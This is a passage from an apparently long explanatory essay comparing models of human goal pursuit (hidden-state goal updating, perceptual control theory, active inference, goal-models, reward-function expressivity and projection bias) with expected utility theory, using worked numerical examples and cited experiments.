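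The defender could say that reconsidering takes effort, or that people dislike giving up. Effort is a plausible explanation when the alternatives are complicated, but the grid had only two targets. A dislike of giving up would explain both experiments, but what counts as giving up depends on the goal the person already has. Two participants with the same tastes could stand on the same square, with the same two targets in view, and walk in opposite directions because they had chosen different targets at the start.

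## Goals as a hidden state that updates itself

Two people with the same tastes, standing in the same place, can walk in opposite directions because they chose different goals earlier. To predict which way they will walk, we need a model in which the goal is a variable that carries over from one moment to the next and sometimes changes.

### A state that carries the past forward

The model has two rules. If h is a person's hidden state at a given moment, then

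probability of each action = π(action | h)

next h = f(h, action, new observation)

A person's hidden state, h, changes with both what she does and what she sees. The model needs no separate record of her past because h already contains everything from it that still affects her behavior.

The hidden state can include beliefs as well as goals. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulate an agent that can tell whether a food source is full only when it is standing there. Elsewhere it relies on a belief. If a full source stays full with probability 0.9 at each step and an empty one refills with probability 0.2, then after the agent leaves a full source, its belief that the food is still there falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.83, then 0.78, and settles near 0.67. The agent's behaviour can therefore change even though it has seen nothing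 new and its objective has stayed the same.

Now suppose that the goal changes too. A student is writing an essay. Her fatigue rises by 2 for each hour of writing and falls by 3 for each hour of rest, but never below 0. She writes until her fatigue exceeds 6, then rests until it is below 2. She checks only at the end of each hour, and her goal changes as follows:

- If her fatigue is above 6, her goal becomes to rest.
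- If it is below 2, her goal becomes to write.
- Otherwise, she keeps the goal she already had.

| Hour | Fatigue at start | Goal | Fatigue at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Write | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Write | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Write | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Write | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | Rest | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | Rest | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | Rest | 0 |

After hour 7 the cycle starts again. The student's fatigue is 2 at the start of both hour 2 and hour 7, but she writes in hour 2 and rests in hour 7. An observer who knew only her exact fatigue would have to guess whether she was about to write or rest. If he measured it partway through an hour, he would have the same problem at any level between 0 and 8.

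He could work out her goal if he knew what she had been doing. At a fatigue of 2, she will continue whatever she was just doing, whether writing or resting. Past behaviour can therefore reveal a hidden state, which is why researchers fit recurrent networks to whole sequences of choices.

One reason to call this variable a goal is that it also explains how the student responds to obstacles. If her laptop breaks in hour 2, she will probably borrow another or continue on paper, but if it breaks in hour 7, she may not even notice. A boiler that comes on below 18°C and goes off above 20°C also has a hidden state, because what it does at 19°C depends on what it was doing before, but it doesn't switch to another way of heating the house if its burner breaks.

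### When people stop to rest

Meyniel, Safra and Pessiglione (2014), in *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest*, tested a model much like the student's on 121 people, most of whom earned money for squeezing a handgrip. In their model, a variable called cost evidence rises during effort and falls during rest. People stop squeezing when it reaches an upper limit and start again when it reaches a lower one. If A is the distance between the limits, then

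length of effort = A / rate of rise

length of rest = A / rate of fall

For the student, A is 6 − 2 = 4. If she switched as soon as she reached each limit, instead of checking once an hour, she would write for 2 hours and rest for 1 hour and 20 minutes.

In one experiment, participants had to squeeze for 1 to 10 seconds, rest for 2 seconds, and then squeeze again for as long as they liked. Longer first efforts led to shorter second ones. When the researchers varied the rest instead, longer rests led to longer efforts, up to a point. Both results fit the model, in which cost evidence left over from the first effort means the second starts closer to the upper limit. Once that evidence has fallen to the lower limit, more rest does not help.

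Meyniel and colleagues also told some participants how hard each trial would be, sometimes incorrectly. Real difficulty shortened their efforts without affecting their rests, while announced difficulty only lengthened their rests. Higher pay led to longer efforts and shorter rests. So when people switched between effort and rest depended on what they expected to gain and suffer, as well as on their muscles. *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost* reports that the same basic model, without the announcements, again fitted best in a new group.

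People seem to have little insight into this variable. When 18 participants rated their exhaustion, their ratings reflected the duration of the effort plus its difficulty, whereas another group's decisions to stop depended on duration multiplied by difficulty. Of the 16 raters who thought one factor had influenced them more, 12 picked the wrong one. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did different tasks at different levels of force. Still, it suggests that asking people why they stopped may not reveal the state that made them stop.

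These experiments support a hidden state with two limits, at least over seconds of hard squeezing. They are weaker evidence about how goals change in general, because participants were trying to earn money the whole time and only alternated between the smaller goals of squeezing and resting.

### Goals that set other goals

Perceptual control theory explains how a lasting goal can produce smaller ones that keep changing. The American control theorist William Powers began developing it in the 1950s. In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) describe a person as acting to keep what she perceives close to a target, called a reference signal. This signal works like a set point, except that another part of the person can change it.

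Suppose a woman feeds a wood stove to keep her cabin at 20°C. She perceives the temperature, compares it with her target, and adds wood in proportion to the difference. If we measure everything in degrees, the temperature settles at

temperature = G/(1 + G) × target + 1/(1 + G) × temperature without a fire

Here G is the loop gain, which measures how strongly she responds to an error.

| Temperature without a fire | G | Cabin temperature | Warming from the stove |
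|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 0 | 5°C | 0°C |
| 5°C | 9 | 18.5°C | 13.5°C |
| 5°C | 99 | 19.85°C | 14.85°C |
| −5°C | 99 | 19.75°C | 24.75°C |

With a gain of 99, a 10-degree drop outside lowers the cabin's temperature by only 0.1 degrees, because the stove provides 9.9 degrees more warming. An observer would see that she burns more wood in cold weather and might conclude that cold makes people burn wood. Powers and colleagues call this the "behavioural illusion". The amount of wood depends mostly on the weather and the cabin, so an observer can learn little about her from it except that she wants to be warm.

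They conclude that people control their perceptions, not their actions. In one of their demonstrations, a participant uses a mouse to move a dot around a square on a screen. The program distorts the movement so that the hand moves in a circle. Participants don't notice, and they still have the impression of moving in a square even after they know the truth.

In the full theory, each level controls its own perception by setting targets for the level below. Suppose the student wants 2,000 words by six o'clock and has 800 at two, so she needs to write 300 words an hour. By four she has written only 400 more, so her hourly target rises to 400, although her goal for six o'clock is the same. Below the hourly target are targets for sentences, then for keystrokes, and only the lowest level moves her muscles.

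Powers and colleagues use reflexes to explain why the levels work through targets. A spinal reflex resists changes in a limb's position, so it should also resist deliberate movement. The brain could switch the reflex off before each movement, but it would be simpler to change the reflex's target and let the reflex move the limb.

Perceptual control theorists propose eleven levels of perception, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and "system concepts", such as a person's idea of herself. They still call the levels tentative after 50 years of revision. Marken (2021) writes in *Exploring the Hierarchy* that some researchers test whether the levels are nested as the theory proposes, while others test what kind of perception each level controls.

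These researchers find out what someone is controlling by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the person resists. When a researcher played the sound of rushing water near some beavers, they piled mud on the loudspeaker, which suggests that they build dams partly to stop that sound. In a test with people, the horizontal position, shape and tilt of a ball on a screen keep changing, and moving the mouse affects all three. Each participant secretly chooses one to hold steady. A program then uses correlations among the variables to identify the choice, and it is right almost every time. The mouse movements correlate best with the two variables the participant is ignoring.

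The evidence is best for simple tasks. In one minute of tracking a moving target, a person's average error was 10 percent of the target's range, and a control model with a delay of about 133 milliseconds matched the person's movements to within 3.6 percent. But few people doubt that we steer a cursor by feedback. Powers and colleagues also cite rats that ate 20 to 25 grams of food a day whether each gram took 20 lever presses or 1,000. They think this can't be explained if reward simply strengthens the behaviour that earns it. That is a good argument against that idea, but a learner whose rewards depend on its bodily deficits, like Keramati and Gutkin's, could also press more when each gram took more presses.

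Perceptual control theory differs more clearly from expected utility theory when two goals conflict. Suppose a manager wants to be both firm and accommodating, and an employee asks for a third extension. If each goal sets a different target for her response, she may settle on something in between that satisfies neither. A utility maximiser would choose the best compromise and have no reason to keep struggling with it. In perceptual control theory, both errors persist, and the two control systems may push harder against each other. Powers and colleagues think unresolved conflicts like this are a major cause of psychological distress, and that people resolve them by changing the higher-level goals.

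On one account, goals change through a process called reorganisation. When a variable the body must control, such as its temperature, stays away from its inherited target, connections in the nervous system start to change at random, and they stop when some arrangement brings the variable back. This would let a person acquire new goals without already having a goal of acquiring them. But a random search through everything an adult might want would be very slow, and it is hard to see which bodily variable would lead someone to give up law for the cello.

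### Goals as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference, a theory that also treats action as a way of reducing a mismatch. In a book review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) explains that a person can reduce a mismatch between her model and the world by changing either one. She changes her model when what she took for an apple turns out to be a frog, and she changes the world when she opens a window because the room is hotter than she likes.

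On this view, goals are optimistic expectations. A person reaching for a cup predicts the sensation of holding it, and her arm moves to make the prediction true. Lundh notes the similarity to Powers's theory, in which people also act to bring about a perception. For longer-term goals, a person expects to end up in the states she prefers and chooses plans that would take her there. The book suggests that apathy may be a failure of this optimism.

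The theory scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ Q(s) × ln(Q(s) / C(s))

ambiguity = Σ Q(s) × H(s)

Q(s) is the probability that the plan will lead to state s. C(s) is the probability of that state under her preferences, so it is high for states she wants to be in. Risk is therefore the gap between what she predicts and what she prefers. H(s) measures how uncertain her observations would be if she were in state s. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) defines ambiguity as uncertainty about future observations, given the hidden state of the world.

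Suppose the student now has an exam, and her preferences assign 0.9 to being ready for it and 0.1 to not being ready. She can reread her notes, which gives her a 0.7 chance of being ready but no way of telling whether she is. Or she can do past papers, which give her a 0.6 chance of being ready, but nine times out of ten her marks will correctly show whether she is.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
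|---|---|---|---|
| Reread notes | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Do past papers | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

She does the past papers because the clearer feedback outweighs the lower chance of being ready. An expected-utility maximiser would also value the feedback if she could use it, for instance by studying more before the exam. If the feedback could not affect any later choice, a maximiser who cared only about being ready would reread her notes.

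Other things being equal, the risk term can favor a less reliable plan, which nobody would choose. If a plan gave the student exactly a 0.9 chance of being ready, her predictions would match her preferences and the risk would be 0. A plan that made her certain to be ready would have a risk of 0.11.

Concentrating her preferences on the best outcomes removes the problem. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that active inference can then choose the actions that maximise reward. The standard version does this only when it plans one step ahead, while a recursive version called sophisticated inference can do it over any fixed number of steps.

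### Why not sit in a dark room?

If people act to minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. Lundh quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes the fact that few people want to do this as evidence that perception and action must have some other purpose.

Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on the person's model. In their theory, the surprise of a situation is −ln P, where P is the probability the person's model gives it. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.3 to spending the afternoon in a lit room with other people, and 0.001 to spending it alone in the dark. The surprise is 1.2 for the lit room and 6.9 for the dark one, so she should avoid the dark room, however predictable it is once she is inside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might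 have different expectations. If the woman finds herself in the dark, she should turn on the light, because this reduces her uncertainty about where she is.

The reply saves the theory only by counting what people want as part of what they expect. *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people want often differs from what they expect. A student may think she will probably fail an exam and still study for it. People have died for political ideals that they knew had almost no chance of success. If we say that such people "expect" success in some deeper sense, perhaps because evolution made them expect good outcomes, the word becomes so vague that no behaviour could count against the theory.

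This is a strong objection to the claim that preferences are only predictions. It does not affect the formula for expected free energy, which has separate terms for what a person predicts (Q) and what she prefers (C). Passing can have a probability of 0.3 in the student's predictions and 0.9 in her preferences. Hemmatian and colleagues do not object to versions of the theory that take preferences as a separate input. Lundh has a related doubt and finds it hard to see how bacteria could have beliefs about which outcomes are likely.

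Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's simulation suggests that the preferences have to be fairly rich. Each agent lived on a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. Each step used energy, and an agent died when it ran out. They gave the active inference agent almost no preferences beyond avoiding running out of energy. It mostly stayed near one of the food sources, where it could eat and where its observations were clear. Another agent, designed to keep as wide a variety of future actions open as possible, travelled between the two sources when it had enough energy.

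So an agent that wants only to survive and to know what is going on may not travel far. To explain why people travel, a defender of active inference would have to give them preferences for new places or for variety, and the explanation would then depend mostly on those preferences. In the simulation, as in the exam example, the preferences are fixed in advance. Active inference describes in detail how beliefs change, but it needs a separate account of how goals change.

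### Steering towards an ideal

Ngo took his idea of a goal-model partly from predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), he adopts the predictive processing idea that beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing, which lets a person compare the two and move from one towards the other.

Ngo contrasts utility functions, which are "global but shallow", with goal-models, which are "local but deep". The difference matters most for how people act. An architect designing a cathedral can see that the nave is too dark for the building she has in mind, so she enlarges the windows. She doesn't need to know how much worse a dark cathedral is than a light one, or whether she would prefer a 70 percent chance of her ideal to the certainty of a decent church. Ngo thinks great architects are great partly because they refuse to consider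 such compromises.

But people sometimes face such gambles. A client may offer the architect a choice between a small chapel for certain and a chance at the cathedral, and her picture of the ideal building isn't enough to predict which she will take. A utility function always yields a prediction, though it may be wrong.

Ngo calls the architect's way of working control and contrasts it with selection, a distinction he takes from the researcher Abram Demski. A rocket homing in on a target keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Similarly, a chief executive may steer her company along a steady path. A school student who hopes to run a company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to select a plan by comparing how likely different plans are to work.

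A commenter objected that the student is also controlling, in Demski's sense, because she can pursue only one career. Selection would be more like a dancer learning half a dozen dances, performing them all for her coach and letting the coach pick the best. This corrects Ngo's use of the term, but his point remains. The student has to compare futures she can only imagine, and a score for each would be useful.

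Ngo thinks steering also influences which plans people select. He makes identity the outermost loop, and he thinks people maintain it by steering. They choose plans that keep true their pictures of themselves, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and they avoid evidence against those pictures. Powers and colleagues similarly put the self at the top of their hierarchy, and they refer to the sociologist Peter Burke's work on "identity control".

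Researchers could test this idea with the method that revealed what beavers control. Suppose they tell a woman who thinks of herself as generous that she scored low on a generosity test. If she is maintaining that picture of herself, she should give more to the next charity that asks, or find fault with the test. If she cares only about her money and the charity's work, the score should make no difference. Powers and colleagues say that researchers have already applied the method to self-image.

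Ngo acknowledges that his idea is unfinished. He writes that he doesn't really know what a world-model is, and a goal-model is supposed to be the same kind of thing. He suspects that both consist of many smaller models that sometimes disagree, but he can't say how these reach enough agreement to produce a single prediction or action. He compares defining a world-model only by its predictions to defining a parliament as something that produces laws, which leaves out the bargaining.

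Another commenter asked where identities come from and why someone prefers one to another. The reply was that people prefer identities that fit the ones they already have, and that the process ultimately goes back to what their brains found rewarding in the past. Someone with a strong identity can endure a great deal of pain for its sake, and some people have held on to theirs under torture.

This answer has the same form as the student's rule for writing and resting, because the next identity depends on the present one and on new experience. It also gives reward learning a role at the start. Ngo's theory would then differ from a theory based on reward mainly in how much the past matters. If he is right, two people who began the past year with different pictures of themselves should respond differently to the same offer, even if they have had the same rewards since. To test this, researchers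 would need to measure identity independently of the choices it is supposed to explain.

### Do people want their goals to change?

A person with a fixed utility function has a good reason to protect it. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some if he took it. The same reasoning applies to harmless changes. Suppose a woman cares only about reading novels, and a course would make her care only about music. The course would replace all her future reading with something worthless by her present utility function, so she should refuse it.

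*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, questions the common assumption that advanced AI will have fixed goals, but much of its argument rests on a claim about humans. Nostalgebraist uses "wrapper" for an outermost process that has one fixed goal and directs all of an agent's abilities towards it. The essay argues that humans seem to have no wrapper, even though they are very capable and can reason from means to ends in many areas of life. Their goals often change, and they often allow or even welcome this.

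People's goals often change in everyday life. Someone who ate meat for years without questioning it comes to care about animals and stops. A mathematician devotes her life to a subject she had never heard of as a child. A believer who wanted above all to serve God loses her faith and has to find something else to live for. Some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value, and they want that change.

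Some of these examples are stronger than others. The believer may have changed her mind about the facts while her deeper values stayed the same, and the mathematician may always have liked solving puzzles. The parents are the hardest to explain with a fixed utility function, because they seek out a change in their values before they can fully appreciate what they will value afterwards. Even so, a fixed utility function could explain their choice if they simply expect to be happier.

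A commenter replied that nostalgebraist had picked atypical goals. Moral and personal values change in strange ways, but homeostasis is a more typical example of a human goal. People need to stay fed, warm and safe, and it is very hard to talk them out of these needs. Experience changes how they meet them, for instance by farming or working for wages, but not the needs themselves. In that respect, people seem to have something like a wrapper.

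Others pointed out that some people starve themselves to death or become martyrs for reasons they find compelling, which could not happen if bodily needs always overrode other goals. The commenter accepted that it was too strong to say there is "no way" to change such goals, but maintained that they are much more robust than most. They do seem more robust, but that doesn't show that they are more central. Bodily needs explain why nearly everyone eats, but not why one person spends her evenings practising the cello and another campaigns for a political party. The commenter agreed that homeostasis does not fully explain human behaviour.

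Changing goals may also tend to become more stable over time. One answer to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* compares an agent with unstable goals to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself, or the two may agree on a compromise and stick to it. Either way, her goals become more stable. People do something similar when they throw away their cigarettes in the morning so they can't smoke in the evening. But this works only if the present self objects to what the later self will want, and the parents-to-be don't object to what they will want later.

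Another answer to the essay explains why people might welcome some changes and resist others. On this account, a person has many values and relies on different ones in different situations. When she meets a situation that her values don't cover, such as choosing between charities, she looks for a new value that does. She might try utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most welfare. If it then implies that she should steal from a friend to help strangers, it conflicts with values she already has, so she modifies it, applies it only to charity or gives it up.

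This account would explain why Gandhi refuses a pill that would overturn his existing values, and why people choose to become parents, which adds new values that most of them can accept. Researchers could test it by checking whether people adopt a new goal more readily in parts of life where they have few settled values, and resist the same goal when it starts to interfere with older values.

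## Whether a utility function can absorb the other models

A defender of expected utility can answer all the other models by saying that hunger, social drives and changing goals may be real, but we can build them into the utility function, so the dispute is only about notation. How good this reply is depends on how we build them in.

### A score of 1 for whatever she does

The kind of utility function that fitted Shah's twitching robot can also fit a person, or a stone lying on the ground. Suppose we had a complete description of what a woman would do after every history she might have had. If we define a utility function that is 1 when all her actions match the description and 0 otherwise, she maximises it whatever she does.

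Critics call this a "just so" utility function. To find out which action it favours, we have to look up what she will do in the description, which already gives us the prediction. Labelling that action 1 and then choosing the action with the highest label adds nothing. If she had done the opposite, another such function would have fitted equally well, so no behaviour could count against the claim that she has a utility function.

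The construction also counts every mistake as a success. No utility function over lunches fits the office worker who paid to trade her salad in a circle, but a just-so function over whole histories does. That function gives the top score to the history in which she pays 30p to get her salad back. Anyone who accepts such functions has to give up the argument that circular preferences are bad for her.

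Defenders answer that generality is useful because comparing the values of a person and a machine requires a format that can represent both. That is a good reason to want one, but just-so functions don't provide the comparison. They give a woman and a chess program each a score of 1 for doing what they do, and we can't learn from those scores whether the two would ever want the same thing. We would need to score something that both can affect, such as the position on a chessboard.

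A better defence is that the just-so function does no harm if a simpler one also fits. People mostly act for understandable reasons, so the simplest function that fits a woman's behaviour will probably be based on food, money and friends rather than a list of her movements. Under this defence, a utility function has to be reasonably short to be worth having. We should also be able to use it to predict how her choice will change in an experiment that makes one outcome more likely and leaves everything else alone.

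*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that some enormously complex function could represent a person's preferences, but doubts that it would be the most useful model. A commenter replied that economists predict a good deal with very simple functions, such as that a higher price reduces demand and that rent control causes shortages. Another commenter called the prediction about prices trivial, but it isn't quite, because demand could have risen. The prediction supports only the simple functions that made it, not the claim that some utility function can fit any behaviour, because that claim is also compatible with a rise in demand.

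### Adding hunger and goals to the situation

Economists who take hunger seriously add it to the description of the situation, which reinforcement learning researchers call the state. Soup then has one utility for an office worker when she is hungry and another when she is full. Her utility function stays the same as her hunger changes. This isn't circular, because we can find out when she last ate before we predict what she will choose.

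The state can include goals in the same way. The student who sometimes writes and sometimes rests at the same level of fatigue is then in a different state when writing than when resting.

Gershman, whose agents choose their own goals, accepts all this. He notes that we can treat hunger as part of the environment by moving the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. His model has two levels, one for choosing a goal and one for pursuing it, and he grants that we can flatten it into an ordinary one-level model with a larger state.

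Gershman keeps the two levels partly because they make planning easier. Suppose a courier can be in any of 100 places and might have any of 20 goals. A one-level planner has to find the best action for 2,000 combinations of place and goal. A courier who has settled on a goal has to plan for only 100 places. But she may stay with a poor goal, because she doesn't compare it with the others while she pursues it. Gershman points out that people do persist in this way, as the players in the fishing game did. He thinks it may even help them when they have many competing goals or when rewards are rare.

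So flattening a model preserves what it can describe but may change its predictions. An ideal planner would find the best plan in either version. A person with limited time may not, and the two-level version predicts the kind of mistake she will make.

### Counting the numbers

Suppose a woman decides each day whether to go for a run. Over ten days, her choices can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and over twenty days, 1,048,576. A utility function over whole histories can give each sequence its own score. She lives through only one of them, so her behaviour leaves almost all the scores undetermined.

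Suppose that she is in one of two hidden states, in training or not. She runs with probability 0.9 when she is in training and 0.1 when she isn't. Each day she has a 5 percent chance of dropping out if she is in training and a 2 percent chance of starting if she isn't. These four numbers and her starting state give a probability for each of the 1,024 sequences, and they also apply to the eleventh day.

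A utility theorist can also include whether the runner is in training as a state, and say that running is worth more to her when she is. The theory is then about as short as the two-state rule. The long list of utilities is therefore an objection to utility functions over whole histories, but not to those with a well-chosen state. However, most of the reduction in length comes from the rule for when she starts and stops training, which her utilities for running and resting don't supply.

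### What rewards can express

Reinforcement learning researchers have asked how much the state must contain for maximising total reward to make an agent pursue a given goal. Here a reward is a number that a designer assigns, not a signal in the brain. A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are some goals that no Markov reward can express.

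A taste for variety is enough to show why. Suppose a woman buys one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants one tea and one coffee in either order. We need four rewards, for morning tea, morning coffee, afternoon tea and afternoon coffee. Both of these days should be best:

morning tea + afternoon coffee

morning coffee + afternoon tea

and both of these should be worse:

morning tea + afternoon tea

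morning coffee + afternoon coffee

But the two good days together contain each of the four rewards exactly once, and so do the two bad days. The two pairs have equal totals, so the good days can't each score higher than both bad days.

Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. They also generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random sets of behaviours aren't much like human goals, so we can infer little about people from these shares.

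Another of their results, more relevant to people, is that a goal may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. So a reward function that fits a woman's behaviour at home could fail at her office even if she has the same goal in both places.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They begin with preferences over whole histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the utility it adds:

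reward for a step = u(history with the step) − u(history before the step)

These rewards always add up correctly, but calculating them may require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also meet a fifth condition. If t is a step that comes before either of two continuations, A and B, then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier step can therefore weaken a preference between later events, but can't reverse it. The woman who likes variety breaks this condition, because she prefers coffee after tea and tea after coffee. Someone who wants to return a favour or keep a promise is likely to break it too, since what she wants to do now depends on what happened before.

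### Rewards with a small memory

In the afternoon, the woman with two drinks needs to remember only what she had in the morning, not everything that has happened. In 2018 Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines, which add a small memory of this kind to the reward. A reward machine has a few internal states. Each event moves it to a new state and produces a reward that depends on the state it was in.

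| Memory | She drinks | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Tea | 0 | Had tea |
| Nothing yet | Coffee | 0 | Had coffee |
| Had tea | Tea | 0 | Finished |
| Had tea | Coffee | 1 | Finished |
| Had coffee | Tea | 1 | Finished |
| Had coffee | Coffee | 0 | Finished |

Now both of the days she likes earn 1, and the others earn 0. Similarly, the agent that should keep moving in one direction needs a memory with five states, one for the start and one for each direction.

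A reward machine's memory depends on its own previous value and the latest event, so the machine has the form of a recursive hidden-state model. It could store the student's current goal as easily as a woman's last drink. A utility theorist who uses a reward machine to account for changing goals has therefore adopted the hidden-state model's variables and update rule. For choices about the present moment, the two models may then differ only in notation.

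But more memory doesn't turn every preference into expected utility. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that dislikes variation in its total reward. Suppose a woman receives £0 or £1 on the toss of a coin, and can then take or refuse an extra £1. She scores each plan by its average total minus three times the variance of that total. If she always takes the extra £1, her total is £1 or £2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the plan scores 0.75. If she takes it only when the toss gave her nothing, her total is always £1, and the plan scores 1.

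Her best plan depends on how the coin landed, so she needs to remember it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth condition and note that a larger state solves it. The larger state reproduces her plan in this game, but her preferences also break the independence axiom. She prefers £2 to £1, yet prefers a certain £1 to an even chance of £1 or £2. Remembering the coin doesn't remove that conflict, and it wouldn't remove the one in the Allais choices. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards can express attitudes to risk, combinations of several objectives, and goals about what an agent could do as well as what it does.

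Bowling and colleagues considered the objection that people often violate the axioms. They replied that a person's goals are distinct from how she pursues them, and that their theorem covers only goals that satisfy the axioms. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means the theorem can't show that people maximise anything.

### Time to think

Including a person's hunger and goals in the state leaves some predictions in dispute, even when everyone agrees on what her hunger and goals are. One is how the time she has to decide affects her choice. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between the possible consequences of each option. Each moment of attention adds to her preference for one option, and she chooses an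 option when her preference for it reaches a threshold.

If a person starts out leaning towards what she already has, a short time limit will favour it, because it lowers the amount of evidence she needs before deciding. With longer to think, she is more likely to pick the better option. She might keep her old phone contract if she has ten seconds to decide and switch if she has ten minutes, although the contracts are the same in both cases.

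A utility theorist can reply that thinking takes time and effort, and that the person choosing between the two contracts is doing her best with limited time. The essay accepts that a mind with unlimited computing power wouldn't need such a process. But the theorist can predict her choice only with an account of how she thinks, which the utilities of the two contracts don't provide.

### Choosing a snack for next week

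Choices about the future provide a cleaner test. Suppose the office worker's utility for chocolate depends on how hungry she is when she eats it. If she orders a snack for next Monday at five, her choice should depend on how hungry she expects to be then. Her hunger when she places the order should matter only if it helps her predict her hunger on Monday.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered a week later either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. They took the orders at one of the same two times of day, so people were probably either full or hungry when they chose. People could choose fruit (apples or bananas) or a less healthy snack, such as a Mars bar or crisps. Each of the four combinations of ordering time and delivery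 time had 50 people.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give the percentages who ordered an unhealthy snack:

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when ordering | 78% | 42% |
| Full when ordering | 56% | 26% |

(The counts in the original paper imply 54 percent instead of 56 and 44 instead of 42, a difference of one person in each group.)

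People took their future hunger into account. On average, expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy orders by 33 percentage points. But being hungry when they ordered also raised it, by 19 points (p < 0.004).

Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, and people in the late afternoon may also have been tired or bored. That possibility doesn't do much to defend the view that people maximise expected utility, because today's boredom is as irrelevant to next week's snack as today's hunger. The result is also hard to reconcile with the opposite theory, that present needs alone determine how attractive things are, because then it shouldn't have mattered when the snack would arrive.

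### Projection bias

Loewenstein and colleagues keep the utility function and change how people predict it. They suppose that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much, and they call this projection bias. If s′ is a person's present state and s is her future one, her prediction of the utility of consuming c is

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0 she predicts perfectly, and if it is 1 she assumes that her tastes will stay as they are.

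Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to the office worker when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and an apple is always worth 5. Her α is 0.4. If she is hungry now and orders for a time when she will be full, she predicts that chocolate will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2. She orders the chocolate, but when it arrives she is full and would rather have the apple.

The snack orders give a rough estimate of α. If people whose hunger was the same both times ordered according to their true tastes, the correct figures are 78 percent for hungry people and 26 percent for full ones, a gap of 52 points. People who were full when they ordered for a time when they would be hungry fell 22 points short of the correct figure, which gives an α of about 0.42. People who were hungry when they ordered for a time when they would be full give an α of about 0.31. These are only approximations, because the formula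 applies to utilities, not percentages.

The same pattern appears with possessions. People who own something usually value it more than people who don't. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners of coffee mugs wanted an average of $6.37 to sell them, while people without mugs would pay only $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each group for accurately guessing the other's price. Owners guessed $3.93 and non-owners $4.39, which correspond to α values of about 0.46 and 0.44. These people were predicting other people's prices, but another study found that people also underestimated their own selling price for a mug before they had it.

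Projection bias explains the snack orders well, but it changes the theory. The office worker still has a utility function, but she now maximises a prediction of it that depends on how she feels when she chooses. To predict her order, we need to know her present hunger as well as her future hunger, whereas the plain enlarged-state model uses only her future hunger.

A defender could say that she does maximise expected utility, but has a false belief about how hungry she will be. Loewenstein and colleagues note that their model would work much the same way if people misjudged their future states instead of their future tastes. But an office worker has been full after lunch and hungry by five on thousands of afternoons. If she revised her beliefs sensibly, she should have corrected this one by now.

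The defender could also add present hunger to the outcome. Perhaps a hungry person enjoys looking forward to chocolate, even chocolate that is a week away. This would fit the orders, but without separate evidence, we are again adjusting the function to fit whatever people do. Researchers could test this by paying people to predict how much they will enjoy the snack when it comes. If hungry people order chocolate for the pleasure of anticipation, their predictions should be as accurate as anyone else's, but if they have projection bias, they should overestimate their enjoyment.

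A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About seven in ten of those who had ordered fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about one in twenty switched the other way. Projection bias can't fully explain this, because many people switched even when they were equally hungry, or equally full, on both occasions.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch with a second adjustment, in which everything later than the present moment counts for only a fraction β of its value. Suppose fruit is worth 25 when she eats it and 200 later, through better health, while chocolate is worth 100 at each time. With β at 0.5, the values are:

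| | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| To eat now | 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 | 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150 |
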